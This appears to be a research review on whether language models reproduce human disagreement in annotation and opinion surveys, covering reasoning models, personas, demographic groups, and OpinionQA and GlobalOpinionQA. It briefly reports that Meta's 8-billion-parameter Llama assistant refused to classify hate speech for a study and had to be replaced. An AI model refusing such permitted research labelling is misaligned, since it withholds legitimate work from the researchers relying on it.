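To make the reasoning models reason for longer, the researchers replaced the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait", either once or twice. This method improves results on mathematics problems, but here it rarely made a statistically significant difference. Tests on SimBench, a benchmark of 20 datasets, also showed no benefit from extra computation at answering time.

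These results seem to conflict with a 2026 test on ChaosNLI, in which Chen and colleagues found that reasoning usually moved models closer to the human distribution. Both studies tested the 32-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of R1. But Chen and colleagues compared each model before and after it reasoned, while Ni and colleagues compared models that had been trained differently. Reasoning could improve a model's estimate even if the training that taught it to reason had made its initial estimate worse.

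Chen and colleagues also tested when reasoning has its effect by cutting each chain of reasoning into ten parts and having the models answer after each one. On the MNLI pairs, most of the reasoning's influence on accuracy came near the end. It explained 18% of the variation after seven parts and 65% after nine. Its influence on the distance from the human distribution stayed low throughout, probably because a chain of reasoning usually ends by stating a conclusion, which fixes the top answer and gives no shares for the others.

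### Most of the "RLVR" models had no RLVR

Ni and colleagues suggest that training on verifiable answers damages a model's ability to capture several defensible answers. The models they chose can't support that explanation, because only the largest reasoning model had itself been trained this way.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek trained the 671-billion-parameter R1 through large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The company made the smaller versions by distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate 800,000 samples generated with R1. Guo and colleagues state that they used only supervised training for these models, without reinforcement learning, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives the same account. Four of the five reasoning models in the experiment are distilled.

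The "RLHF" label is also doubtful for the smallest assistant. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant refused to classify hate speech, so Ni and colleagues replaced it with Tulu 3.1, which the research institute Ai2 had built on the same base model. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on the previous version, introduced RLVR as a final stage of training, and Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct* lists Tulu 3.1 among the models that finished with that stage. The 8-billion-parameter model labelled "RLHF" had therefore been trained with RLVR, unlike the model of the same size labelled "RLVR".

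R1 and V3 are the only pair in which the reasoning model had been through large-scale RLVR. On divided items, R1 had a smaller gap than the better of V3's two results in 5 of 10 comparisons, though two of those differences were only 0.001. The four smaller reasoning models had the smaller gap in 4 of 40. The reasoning models' poor results therefore come almost entirely from distilled models. The experiment gives little reason to think that RLVR itself does the harm, but ten comparisons between two models are too few to rule it out. R1 is also not a pure test of RLVR, because its last round of reinforcement learning also covered general-purpose requests and mainly improved its scores on user preference.

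Like Lee and colleagues' test, the experiment can't show what instruction tuning removes, because all ten models had been through some kind of post-training.

### Always guessing 50%

The paper omits a simple baseline: always predicting 50% without reading the posts. On every divided item, the minority share is between a third and a half, so this prediction is off by at most 0.167. On a 3–2 split, it is off by exactly 0.1.

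The table below shows each setting's average gap on the divided items. The averages are calculated from the published results and cover the five datasets and, for the language models, five model sizes.

| Source of the prediction | Average gap, no examples | Average gap, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants, direct answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Assistants, step-by-step prompting | 0.211 | 0.238 |
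| Reasoning models | 0.246 | 0.264 |
| Always 50% (arithmetic) | at most 0.167 | at most 0.167 |

Only 5 of the 150 individual verbalized results, and none of the sampled results, were below 0.167. The lowest was 0.156. Most of the models would have done better on these items by answering "half" every time, regardless of the text.

Comparing the models with a constant guess of 50% is harsh in one respect, because the models didn't know that the researchers had picked the items for disagreement. On a random sample, that guess would do badly, since it would be off by 0.5 on every unanimous item. Guesses near the middle score well on a set of divided items, as the even split did on ChaosNLI, and this may explain part of the assistants' advantage over the reasoning models.

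How the researchers selected items adds to the problem. Many items had only about five annotators, and panels that small sometimes split by chance. If 20% of a population would call a post hateful, a random panel of five will still divide 3–2 about 26% of the time. The post then enters the divided set with a recorded share of 40% or 60%, and a model that correctly predicts 20% is marked as off by at least 0.2.

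### Small models trained on human labels

Ni and colleagues compared the language models with two encoders, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, which are much smaller models that output a number or a label instead of writing a reply. They trained each encoder to predict the share of annotators who chose a label, a form of training on soft labels. They used 2,000 training items for the Gab and GoEmotions tasks and 1,250 for the chatbot preferences.

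The next table compares DeBERTa's results on the random samples with the best of the 30 verbalized results from language models on each dataset.

| Dataset | Correlation, DeBERTa | Correlation, best language model | Gap, DeBERTa | Gap, best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab hate speech | 0.554 | 0.461 | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| Positive emotion | 0.336 | 0.274 | 0.178 | 0.201 |
| Negative emotion | 0.530 | 0.444 | 0.168 | 0.198 |
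| Ambiguous emotion | 0.289 | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.230 |
| Chatbot preference | 0.020 | 0.230 | 0.269 | 0.230 |

DeBERTa did better than the language models on four of the five datasets, even though the comparison used the best of 30 language model results, which overstates their performance. On those four datasets, DeBERTa reached a correlation above 0.5 on posts it had never seen. It could not have done so if the human disagreement were only noise, so the disagreement follows patterns that a model can learn.

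Chatbot preferences are the exception, with both encoders showing a correlation near zero, perhaps because 1,250 examples are too few for a task that requires comparing two long answers. Yet ModernBERT's average gap on the divided chatbot items was only 0.094, the smallest in the study, probably because it had learned almost nothing and predicted close to 50% for every pair.

Larger language models were not a substitute for human labels. Ni and colleagues tested the effect of model size in 30 combinations of dataset and prompt setting. Accuracy on the majority label rose with size in 87% of them, but the gap on divided items shrank in only 57%. On negative emotions, larger models tended to be worse at predicting disagreement in the random sample.

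### Emotion labels and emotion uncertainty

A later study, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion with newer models. It also used GoEmotions, but kept all 28 categories. The researchers sampled 2,000 comments and asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B about each one 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. They then checked whether each model's answers had higher entropy on the comments whose human labels had high entropy.

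The correlations were weak, between 0.20 and 0.24 for the four models, compared with 0.47 for a version of RoBERTa trained on GoEmotions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought the models' distributions somewhat closer to the human ones, and the two open models improved much more than the two commercial ones.

How well a model matched people depended heavily on the emotion. The share of model answers naming gratitude correlated with the human share at 0.59 to 0.76, compared with 0.05 to 0.18 for "realization". Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to how openly texts express each emotion. People who feel grateful usually write "thanks", while realizing something has no standard vocabulary, so a reader has to infer it from context. The researchers scored each emotion category on how closely its texts resembled its name and how often they contained words from an emotion dictionary. This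 score correlated at 0.51 with how well models matched people in that category.

The paper's title overstates how well the models match human labels. On comments where every annotator chose the same emotion, the language models' average divergence from the human labels was between 0.31 and 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Since the annotators agreed on these comments, their uncertainty can't explain the gaps. Three of the four models also chose "disapproval" and "annoyance" too often and "neutral" too rarely. Using some human labels to correct for such biases reduced the overall divergence by up to 14%, but every model still did much worse than RoBERTa.

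The study used only sampled distributions, which probably made the models look worse at recognizing uncertainty. On the negative-emotion task from the same collection, Ni and colleagues got average correlations of 0.24 to 0.36 from verbalized shares, while those from sampled answers rarely exceeded 0.2. The two studies used different measures, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. The human labels are also a rough measure of disagreement, because with three to five annotators and 28 categories, "everybody disagreed" may mean that three people picked three neighbouring emotions.

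### Finding the texts that divide people

Other studies from 2026 report more encouraging results, mostly because their task is easier. They test whether a model can identify the texts that people disagree about, without requiring it to predict the exact split.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared disagreement between different models with disagreement between people. They took one yes/no classification task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per task. Thirteen language models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers themselves labelled the texts independently, using the same instructions. The models disagreed with one another more on texts that also divided the researchers. All but one older model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and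 more often than the crowd workers did.

Nakamura and colleagues trace the shared disagreement to ambiguous texts and unclear instructions. When they clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement increased among the human coders and between the coders and the models. The three coders were all doctoral students trained in political science, though, and people with such similar backgrounds have fewer reasons to disagree. The result may not apply to hate speech, where the annotators' own experiences matter more.

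*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that labels varied far more between models from different companies than between models from the same company. Asking one model to imitate individual experts, with their writing and dissertations in the prompt, produced relatively little variation. On 825 passages that experts had already labelled, the majority vote of GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less accurate as the three models disagreed more. Their disagreement is therefore an easy way to choose which passages a person should check. But the three models are not a sample of public opinion, so a 2–1 vote among them does not imply that people would split 67/33.

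A single model's stated probabilities contain some of the same information. *Beyond Hard Labels* asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for a probability for each category. One of its datasets contains 3,575 news sentences, each labelled by five people as factual, opinion or mixed. When a model labelled a sentence factual or opinion, a larger share of annotators generally agreed when the stated probability was higher. There was no such trend for the "mixed" label. For all three models, and on both datasets with repeated human labels, the full set of probabilities was also closer to the human votes than the model's top label alone. For Claude Sonnet 5 on the news sentences, the average divergence from the human votes was 0.130 for the full set of probabilities and 0.259 for the top label.

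However, the comparison doesn't include an even split across the labels as a baseline, so some of the improvement may come simply from spreading probability across them. On the hate speech dataset, GPT-5.6 Luna's probabilities were only slightly closer than its top label (0.268 against 0.293). Even so, when the researchers combined the probabilities with a small set of human labels to estimate statistics such as how opinion differs between news outlets, the errors were smaller than with top labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

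A model's uncertainty is least useful as a warning when the model is confident about a label that no annotator chose. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) call labels that no annotator chose ghost predictions. They tested four small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on four collections of online comments that annotators had rated on scales for hate speech, offensiveness, violence or unacceptability. As in the other studies, all four models were less certain when annotators disagreed more. But the two larger models were more confident than the two smaller ones on ghost predictions, even though the smaller models were generally more confident across all predictions.

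Some ghost predictions occur because few people rated each comment. In three of the four collections, five or six annotators used a scale with four or five levels, and another annotator might well have chosen a rating that none of them did. A ghost prediction in these collections could be a mistake or a view the panel missed. The fourth collection had about 32 annotators per comment, who used 92% of the available ratings on average, so a ghost prediction there is much stronger evidence of an error.

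## Annotators and groups in the minority

A minority answer is one that fewer people choose than the leading answer, while a minority group is a small part of the population, whatever answers its members give. A model can leave out a minority answer, or it can match the overall split of answers and still misrepresent a minority group.

Suppose that 90% of a population belongs to a majority group and 10% to a minority group. In the majority group, 30% call a post hateful, and in the minority group, 80% do. Across the whole population, 35% call it hateful, so "hateful" is the minority answer. Most of the people who give that answer, 27 out of every 35, belong to the majority group.

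| Share who answer "hateful" | Majority group | Minority group | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 80% | 35% |
| Model A: always answers "not hateful" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B: ignores groups | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Model C: exaggerates the difference | 28% | 98% | 35% |

Model A no longer gives the minority answer. Models B and C match the overall population exactly, with a total variation distance (TVD) of zero, but misrepresent both groups. Model B is off by 45 points for the minority group and 5 for the majority group, but these errors cancel in the total because the minority group is so small. Model C gets the direction of the difference between the groups right but shows almost no disagreement within the minority group.

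### Annotators who differ from the majority

In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) found several cases in which a model's labels resembled those of an unusual annotator more than the majority's. They used the individual labels of 11 annotators. Six had labelled comments from GoEmotions, and five had labelled Reddit comments for moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. They tested six post-trained versions of Llama and GPT.

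The team wanted to separate what a model already assumes about a task (its prior) from what it learns from examples. To measure the prior, they put 45 comments in the prompt with randomly shuffled labels, which show the format and the available labels but not which label fits which comment. They then used the same comments in the same order with either one annotator's real labels or the majority labels. Any improvement over the shuffled labels must come from the link between comments and labels.

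On tasks like these, language models do worse than a small BERT-based system trained for the purpose, and they seem to ignore the examples in the prompt. Chochlakis and colleagues tested their suspicion that majority labels were part of the cause. They reasoned that combining annotators can produce labels that follow no consistent rule. In their illustration, annotators' politics determine their labels, and comments are assigned to annotators at random. Some comments go mostly to Democrats and others mostly to Republicans, so the majority label reflects Democrats' views on some comments and Republicans' views on others.

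The results fit this account. The models predicted the majority labels less well than they predicted most individual annotators' labels. The majority labels ranked on average at the 22nd percentile with real labels in the prompt and at the 33rd with shuffled labels. Annotators who were less like the majority also tended to be easier to predict, and including their labels in the prompt tended to improve the predictions more. Of 24 correlations between an annotator's similarity to the majority and these two outcomes, 17 were negative, six of them significantly, and only one was significantly positive.

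One annotator applied the label "authority" more readily than the other annotators did, often when a comment merely mentioned an authority figure. With this annotator's labels in the prompt, the models' scores for "authority" rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt style. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the score rose from 0.115 to 0.276, where 1 is perfect. So models can pick up an annotator's consistent habit from examples, although Chochlakis and colleagues note that a frequent label is also easier to learn.

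Aggregation explains only part of the models' poor performance. They still performed much worse than the small trained system, and the team attributes the rest of the gap to other factors, such as the complexity of the tasks.

The evidence that the models match unusual annotators is also weaker than the count of 17 out of 24 makes it seem. Every correlation uses the same 11 people, each judged on 71 to 100 comments, and the team didn't correct for the number of tests. When the models reasoned step by step, the trend went in both directions. For the priors alone, 7 of 12 correlations were negative, and only two of those were significant. Some annotators who differ from the majority do match the models better than the majority labels do, but the study can't establish this as a general rule. A model that happens to resemble one of these annotators still gives a single answer. The study also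 doesn't concern minority groups, because "minority" here refers to people whose labels are unusual, not to a demographic group.

### Demographic labels and individual histories

A model that can learn one annotator's habits might also learn those of a group. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this and checked what the models had learned. They combined five datasets in which people rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The combined data contains 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, along with each annotator's age, gender, race and education.

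The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model to predict the rating that a particular annotator gave a particular text. One version received only the text. The other three also received the annotator's four attributes, an identification number, or both. The team repeated each experiment 30 times.

For new texts rated by annotators from the training data, the attributes helped a little and the identification number helped much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. For annotators the model had never seen, neither improved meaningfully on the text alone. The number could not help there, because the model had seen no ratings linked to it. But if the model had learned how, say, older women with a college degree rate offensive comments, the attributes should have helped with a new annotator who fits that description.

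To find out why the attributes had helped with familiar annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set with people who shared a common one. The attributes helped most for unique combinations and gave no consistent gain for common ones. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model learns how she rates texts without learning anything about other women like her.

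The models given individual annotators' histories came closest to the real distribution of ratings on texts with above-median disagreement. On every task except offensiveness, they did almost as well on these texts as on texts where annotators agreed.

These results make it risky to predict a group's view from its label, but they don't show that groups have no distinct views. If 35% of one group and 45% of another call a comment offensive, the best guess for any individual in either group is "not offensive". Knowing the group doesn't change the prediction, even though the 10-point difference could matter a great deal to the smaller group. Annotators' attributes also matter more when the text concerns their own identity, as with LGBTQ annotators and homophobic content or Muslim immigrants and tweets about immigration, but the five datasets are mostly general.

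Other findings are mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which identification numbers predicted ratings less accurately than either annotators' attributes or the text alone. They suggest that differences in datasets and model designs may explain the conflicting results. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Hu and Collier, who found that attributes such as age, gender and education explain less than 10% of the variation in people's labels on most subjective tasks, so even a perfect model of those attributes would leave most disagreement unexplained.

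### Models that answer as a member of a group

Many researchers skip the training and just tell a model whom to imitate. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) ran the strongest test of this practice against real members of the groups. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. They told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of, for example, a non-binary person living in America. The people and the models answered open-ended questions, with 100 answers per identity from each source.

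Some participants answered as themselves and others imitated a group they didn't belong to, so the researchers could check whether the models sounded more like members of a group or like outsiders imitating them. They made 24 comparisons per identity (six similarity measures for each of four models) on the question of what it is like to have that identity in American society. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

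Nearly every model also gave less varied answers than real members of the group, on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. The researchers sorted all answers into five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. When answering as non-binary people, the models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Real non-binary participants included someone who uses both "he" and "they", and someone who wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary.

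Parts of this comparison are biased towards finding more diversity among the humans. Participants placed their own answers in the five categories, while GPT-3.5 sorted the models' answers, and if it avoided extreme categories, the models would look more uniform. A hundred people also write in different styles, which raises some of the text-based measures even when their opinions are the same. But the result held across measures with different weaknesses, so these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

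Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace the errors to training. Online text rarely states who wrote it, and text that names a group is often by outsiders, which would explain why the models sound like outsiders. Their explanation for the uniformity is less convincing. They argue that the standard training loss, cross-entropy, rewards a model for the more likely answer. But on average this loss is

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

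where $p_i$ is how often answer $i$ occurs in the training text and $q_i$ is the model's probability for it. The loss is smallest when $q_i = p_i$ for every answer, so a model that sees a 60/40 split does best by predicting 60/40. The uniformity may come from a later stage of training instead. The study can't settle this, because it included no base models.

Naming an identity hardly changed how people or models answered the annotation tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, so the researchers found no sign that models sounded like outsiders in these tasks. This makes the case against personas weaker for labelling texts than for describing experiences or political opinions.

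### Do personas shrink or exaggerate group differences?

Besides making each group too uniform, language models can get the distance between groups wrong. Two recent studies seem to contradict each other on this second error.

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) found that models make groups look more alike than they are. The study used two surveys of Americans, with 1,000 and 1,513 respondents. Fourteen models predicted a respondent's next answer from eight earlier ones, with or without the respondent's demographic record. The models preserved group differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or even reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality, most of all between religious and ethnic groups. Larger models made the same errors.

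The researchers also gave models a respondent's own earlier answers together with the record of a randomly chosen stranger. They then sorted the predictions in two ways, by the label in the prompt and by the respondent's actual group. More group differences appeared when they sorted by the label. A model can therefore reproduce a known difference between Democrats and Republicans by responding to the word "Democrat" while making little use of the person's earlier answers. This weakens a common check on simulated surveys, which is whether they reproduce known group differences.

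Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found instead that models exaggerated differences between groups. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, only demographic descriptions of people, and compared the models' answers with those from an American survey and a survey covering 63 countries. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

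Much of that contrast can arise because a model's answers vary less within each group, even if the distance between groups stays the same. For example, if two equally large groups average 2.9 and 3.1 on a five-point scale, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1, group membership explains about 1% of the variation. If a model keeps both averages but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1, membership explains 50%.

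That can't be the whole explanation, because Chen, Zhu and Zheng also report that models widened the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. How the researchers obtained the answers probably matters. Wang, Shan and Ku calculated a probability for every answer option and supplied earlier answers, so the model had more than the label to go on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng asked for a single answer in one of their two prompt formats. If 45% of one group and 55% of another agree with a statement, a model that always gives each group's most common answer will show 0% and 100% agreement, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. Groups can therefore look too similar in a model's probabilities even when they look too different in the answers users receive.

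### Replies in defence of personas

One reply is that the prompts were crude. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also tried names such as "Darnell Pierre" in place of "Black man". The answers often moved closer to those of real Black men and women but still differed from them, and names helped less for White people. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that names and interview-style prompts reduced stereotypes and disparities between groups, and brought answers closer to people's opinions. Raising the temperature worked less well. GPT-4 became incoherent at a temperature of 1.4, and its answers were still less varied than people's by three of the four measures.

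Giving a model a longer description of a person might also help. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) uses base models with detailed life stories and cites work by Kang and colleagues in which longer stories improved accuracy on a test of social attitudes. But more information doesn't reliably make a model answer like a specific person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) examined "digital twins", models that each imitate one real person using extensive data about them. The twins' answers were closer to those of a model that knew only the person's demographics than to the person's own. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a study that built twins from more than 500 answers per person and found a correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' responses and those of the people they imitated.

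*Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that richer personas can't solve the problem, because they still treat identity as fixed while people's behavior changes with context. Simple personas may not help at all. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), adding demographic details to survey questions brought no consistent improvement across two models, and accuracy sometimes dropped noticeably for groups with few respondents.

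### Several views within each group

Personas may fail because one imagined person stands for a whole group. A possible remedy is to imagine several people who disagree. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Demographic Pluralism* to recover minority answers. They define majority-default collapse as a model concentrating probability on one option when a substantial share of people chose others.

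GlobalOpinionQA is a collection of international survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. In 56.8% of its 28,763 question-country pairs, no option had more than 60% of the answers, which the researchers count as having no clear majority. That cutoff is arbitrary, and it means a 58/42 split counts as having no clear majority. With a cutoff of 55% the share is 46.3%, and with 65% it is 66.0%. At any of these cutoffs, a model that returns only the leading answer would misrepresent opinion in a large share of cases.

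The method works without any survey answers:

1. A language model picks the attributes relevant to the question. Age and gender are always included, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional.
2. The researchers combine these into groups and estimate each group's size from public statistics, multiplying the shares as if the attributes were independent. They remove impossible groups, and a language model removes implausible ones. About 32 groups remain on average.
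3. A model writes a persona for each group and then several different views that such a person might hold. For a question about Germany's influence in the European Union, one Belgian persona received both "too great" and "just right".
4. A model gives a probability for each answer option from each point of view.

The best version averages the views within each group and then gives all groups equal weight:

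$$P(o) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}P_{ij}(o)$$

Here $n$ is the number of groups, $m_i$ is the number of views in group $i$, and $P_{ij}(o)$ is the probability of option $o$ from view $j$ in that group.

The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the real answers on GlobalOpinionQA. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method, averages answers based on models trained on different communities' texts.

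| Method | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names only the country | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Groups, one view each | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.385 | 0.396 |
| Several views, no groups | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
| Several views in each group | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

The full method reduced the distance by 13% to 25% compared with Modular Pluralism, and by 8% to 26% on a subset of health and environment questions.

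Several views without demographic groups gave roughly 60% to 70% of the improvement over naming only the country. Groups with a single view each barely helped the two Qwen models. This agrees with *Beyond Demographics*, which found that a demographic label alone carries little information about how a person will answer.

Some of the improvement may come from averaging. Wu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, and if that setting applied to the option probabilities, it would turn a 60/40 split into about 98/2. A single prompt would then put nearly all the probability on one option partly because of the setting, while an average over dozens of views would still spread out. They also didn't include an even split across the options as a baseline. They attribute the gains mainly to questions without a clear majority. But compared with a prompt that names only the country, the distance for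 Mistral, the model in that analysis, fell from 0.30 to 0.26 on those questions and from 0.35 to 0.32 on the others.

It is also odd that equal weights worked slightly better than weights based on population size. A country's total is the average of its groups weighted by size, so correct group estimates and sizes would reproduce it exactly. The researchers found that their estimates tended to be worse for the larger groups, which have less influence under equal weighting.

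They checked whether errors in the groups cancelled out in the national totals, as in Model B at the start of this section. They used individual survey responses to reconstruct the real answers of 79% of the groups. When Qwen2.5 wrote several views instead of one, the average distance within groups fell from 0.381 to 0.267, so the improvement was not limited to the national totals. The distance for whole countries was lower, at 0.211, so the method still described countries better than the groups within them. Part of that difference is probably noise, because many groups contain few respondents.

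## Opinion surveys before and after preference tuning

The claim that assistant training narrows a model's range of opinion grew out of two 2023 studies that gave language models public opinion surveys that thousands of people had answered. Earlier researchers had asked models political questions and found that assistants tended to lean left. Those tests measured which side a model took, while survey results also show how many people take the other side.

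A third study from the same year argued that base models had scored well on such tests for the wrong reason. Newer models have since replaced all those in these studies, but the dispute between the studies shaped how researchers now test for a loss of spread in models' answers.

### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. The topics include guns, race, privacy, family life and trust in science. Each poll had about 2,500 to 10,200 respondents, from a panel that Pew recruits through randomly chosen addresses. The researchers calculated the distribution of answers for all respondents together and for 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and political party.

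They gave each question to nine models and read the token probabilities of the answer letters. Most questions have ordered options, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so they compared models with people using the Wasserstein distance. Their representativeness score turns this distance into a similarity and averages it over all questions:

$$R = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_m(q), D_O(q))}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

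Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $N_q$ is the number of options in question $q$ (leaving out "Refused"), and $W$ is the distance in steps between the model's distribution $D_m$ and the respondents' distribution $D_O$. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Replacing $D_O$ with one group's answers gives the score for that group.

The table below shows the scores when the researchers put the options in random order. This changed the scores slightly, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. The "j1" models come from AI21 Labs and the others from OpenAI.

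| Model | Type | All respondents | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande | base | 0.809 | 0.794 | 0.806 | 0.784 |
| j1-jumbo | base | 0.805 | 0.793 | 0.801 | 0.779 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | tuned | 0.801 | 0.793 | 0.796 | 0.776 |
| ada | base | 0.814 | 0.805 | 0.811 | 0.787 |
| davinci | base | 0.804 | 0.791 | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| text-ada-001 | tuned | 0.656 | 0.652 | 0.655 | 0.647 |
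| text-davinci-001 | tuned | 0.666 | 0.648 | 0.670 | 0.678 |
| text-davinci-002 | tuned | 0.710 | 0.686 | 0.713 | 0.727 |
| text-davinci-003 | tuned | 0.682 | 0.661 | 0.687 | 0.708 |

OpenAI's tuned models match the American public's opinions much less closely than its base models do. Santurkar and colleagues found that most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study was closer to the public as a whole than any model was.

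The paper attributes the drop to training on human feedback, but the table doesn't support attributing it to preference training in particular. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on answers written by people, without reinforcement learning. Yet text-davinci-001 scores 0.138 below davinci, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scores slightly higher than text-davinci-001.

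The base and tuned models also aren't well matched. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, code-davinci-002, and then improved it to make text-davinci-003, so comparing either with davinci mixes the effect of tuning with other changes. AI21's tuned version of j1-grande scores only 0.008 lower than j1-grande itself. The small difference could mean that some kinds of tuning do little harm, or that j1-grande had already been instruction-tuned. Santurkar and colleagues warn of the second possibility because AI21 published few details.

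### Whose opinions the answers resembled

The base models best matched low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, while OpenAI's larger tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. When the answer options were shuffled, the base model davinci scored 0.811 for people earning less than $30,000 and 0.790 for those earning $100,000 or more. The tuned model text-davinci-003 scored higher for the wealthier group, with 0.692 compared to 0.674 for the lower-income group.

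Text-davinci-003 matches liberals better than conservatives, but tuning did not bring it closer to liberals. Its score for liberals is lower than davinci's (0.708 against 0.782), and its score for conservatives is lower still.

Santurkar and colleagues point out that these groups resemble the workers OpenAI said it hired for an earlier model, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. They don't claim that these workers caused the shift, because OpenAI hasn't published who gave feedback on its commercial models. The groups that all nine models represented poorly included people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

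The strongest evidence of narrowing is that text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option on most questions. For example, it gave more than 99% to approval of Joe Biden. Democrats disagree with one another far more than that, even on contentious topics such as gun rights.

To see whose views these one-sided answers matched, the researchers adjusted each political group's answer distribution until nearly all the weight was on the most common answer. The answers of text-davinci-003 resembled the adjusted distributions for liberals and moderates, so comparing only the most common answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats. The political lean also varied by topic, and both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to conservatives on religion.

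Telling the models which group to imitate helped only a little. The researchers tried this for 22 groups on 500 questions that often divide them. They described each group in three ways and kept whichever worked best on each question, so the results are better than a user could expect. Most models improved by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. Even with this help, text-davinci-003 scored 0.767 for Democrats and 0.748 for Republicans, compared with 0.840 and 0.832 for davinci.

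### GlobalOpinionQA

OpinionQA covers only Americans. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which Wu and colleagues later used. It contains 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, which interviews at least 1,200 people in each country.

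The Anthropic researchers tested one of the company's assistants. Anthropic had trained it with RLHF, using feedback mainly from North Americans, and with Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles. The researchers compared the assistant's token probabilities for each question with the answers from each country, then averaged the similarity (1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance) over all questions.

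When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think a likely cause is that the training data and feedback were mostly in English. They also compared versions of the model with different amounts of RLHF. They expected the amount to matter, but found no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled.

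The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer. Across the survey, this made its answers most similar to those of the named country. On individual questions, though, it sometimes moved most of its probability from one answer to another. For example, about 31% of both Americans and Russians said sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked to answer as a Russian. With that prompt, it gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it. Its explanation referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

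Sometimes naming a country made the model's answers less like those of people who live there. By default, the model mostly agreed that people are better off in a free market, as most Turkish respondents do. When asked to answer as someone from Turkey, it mostly disagreed and cited concern about inequality.

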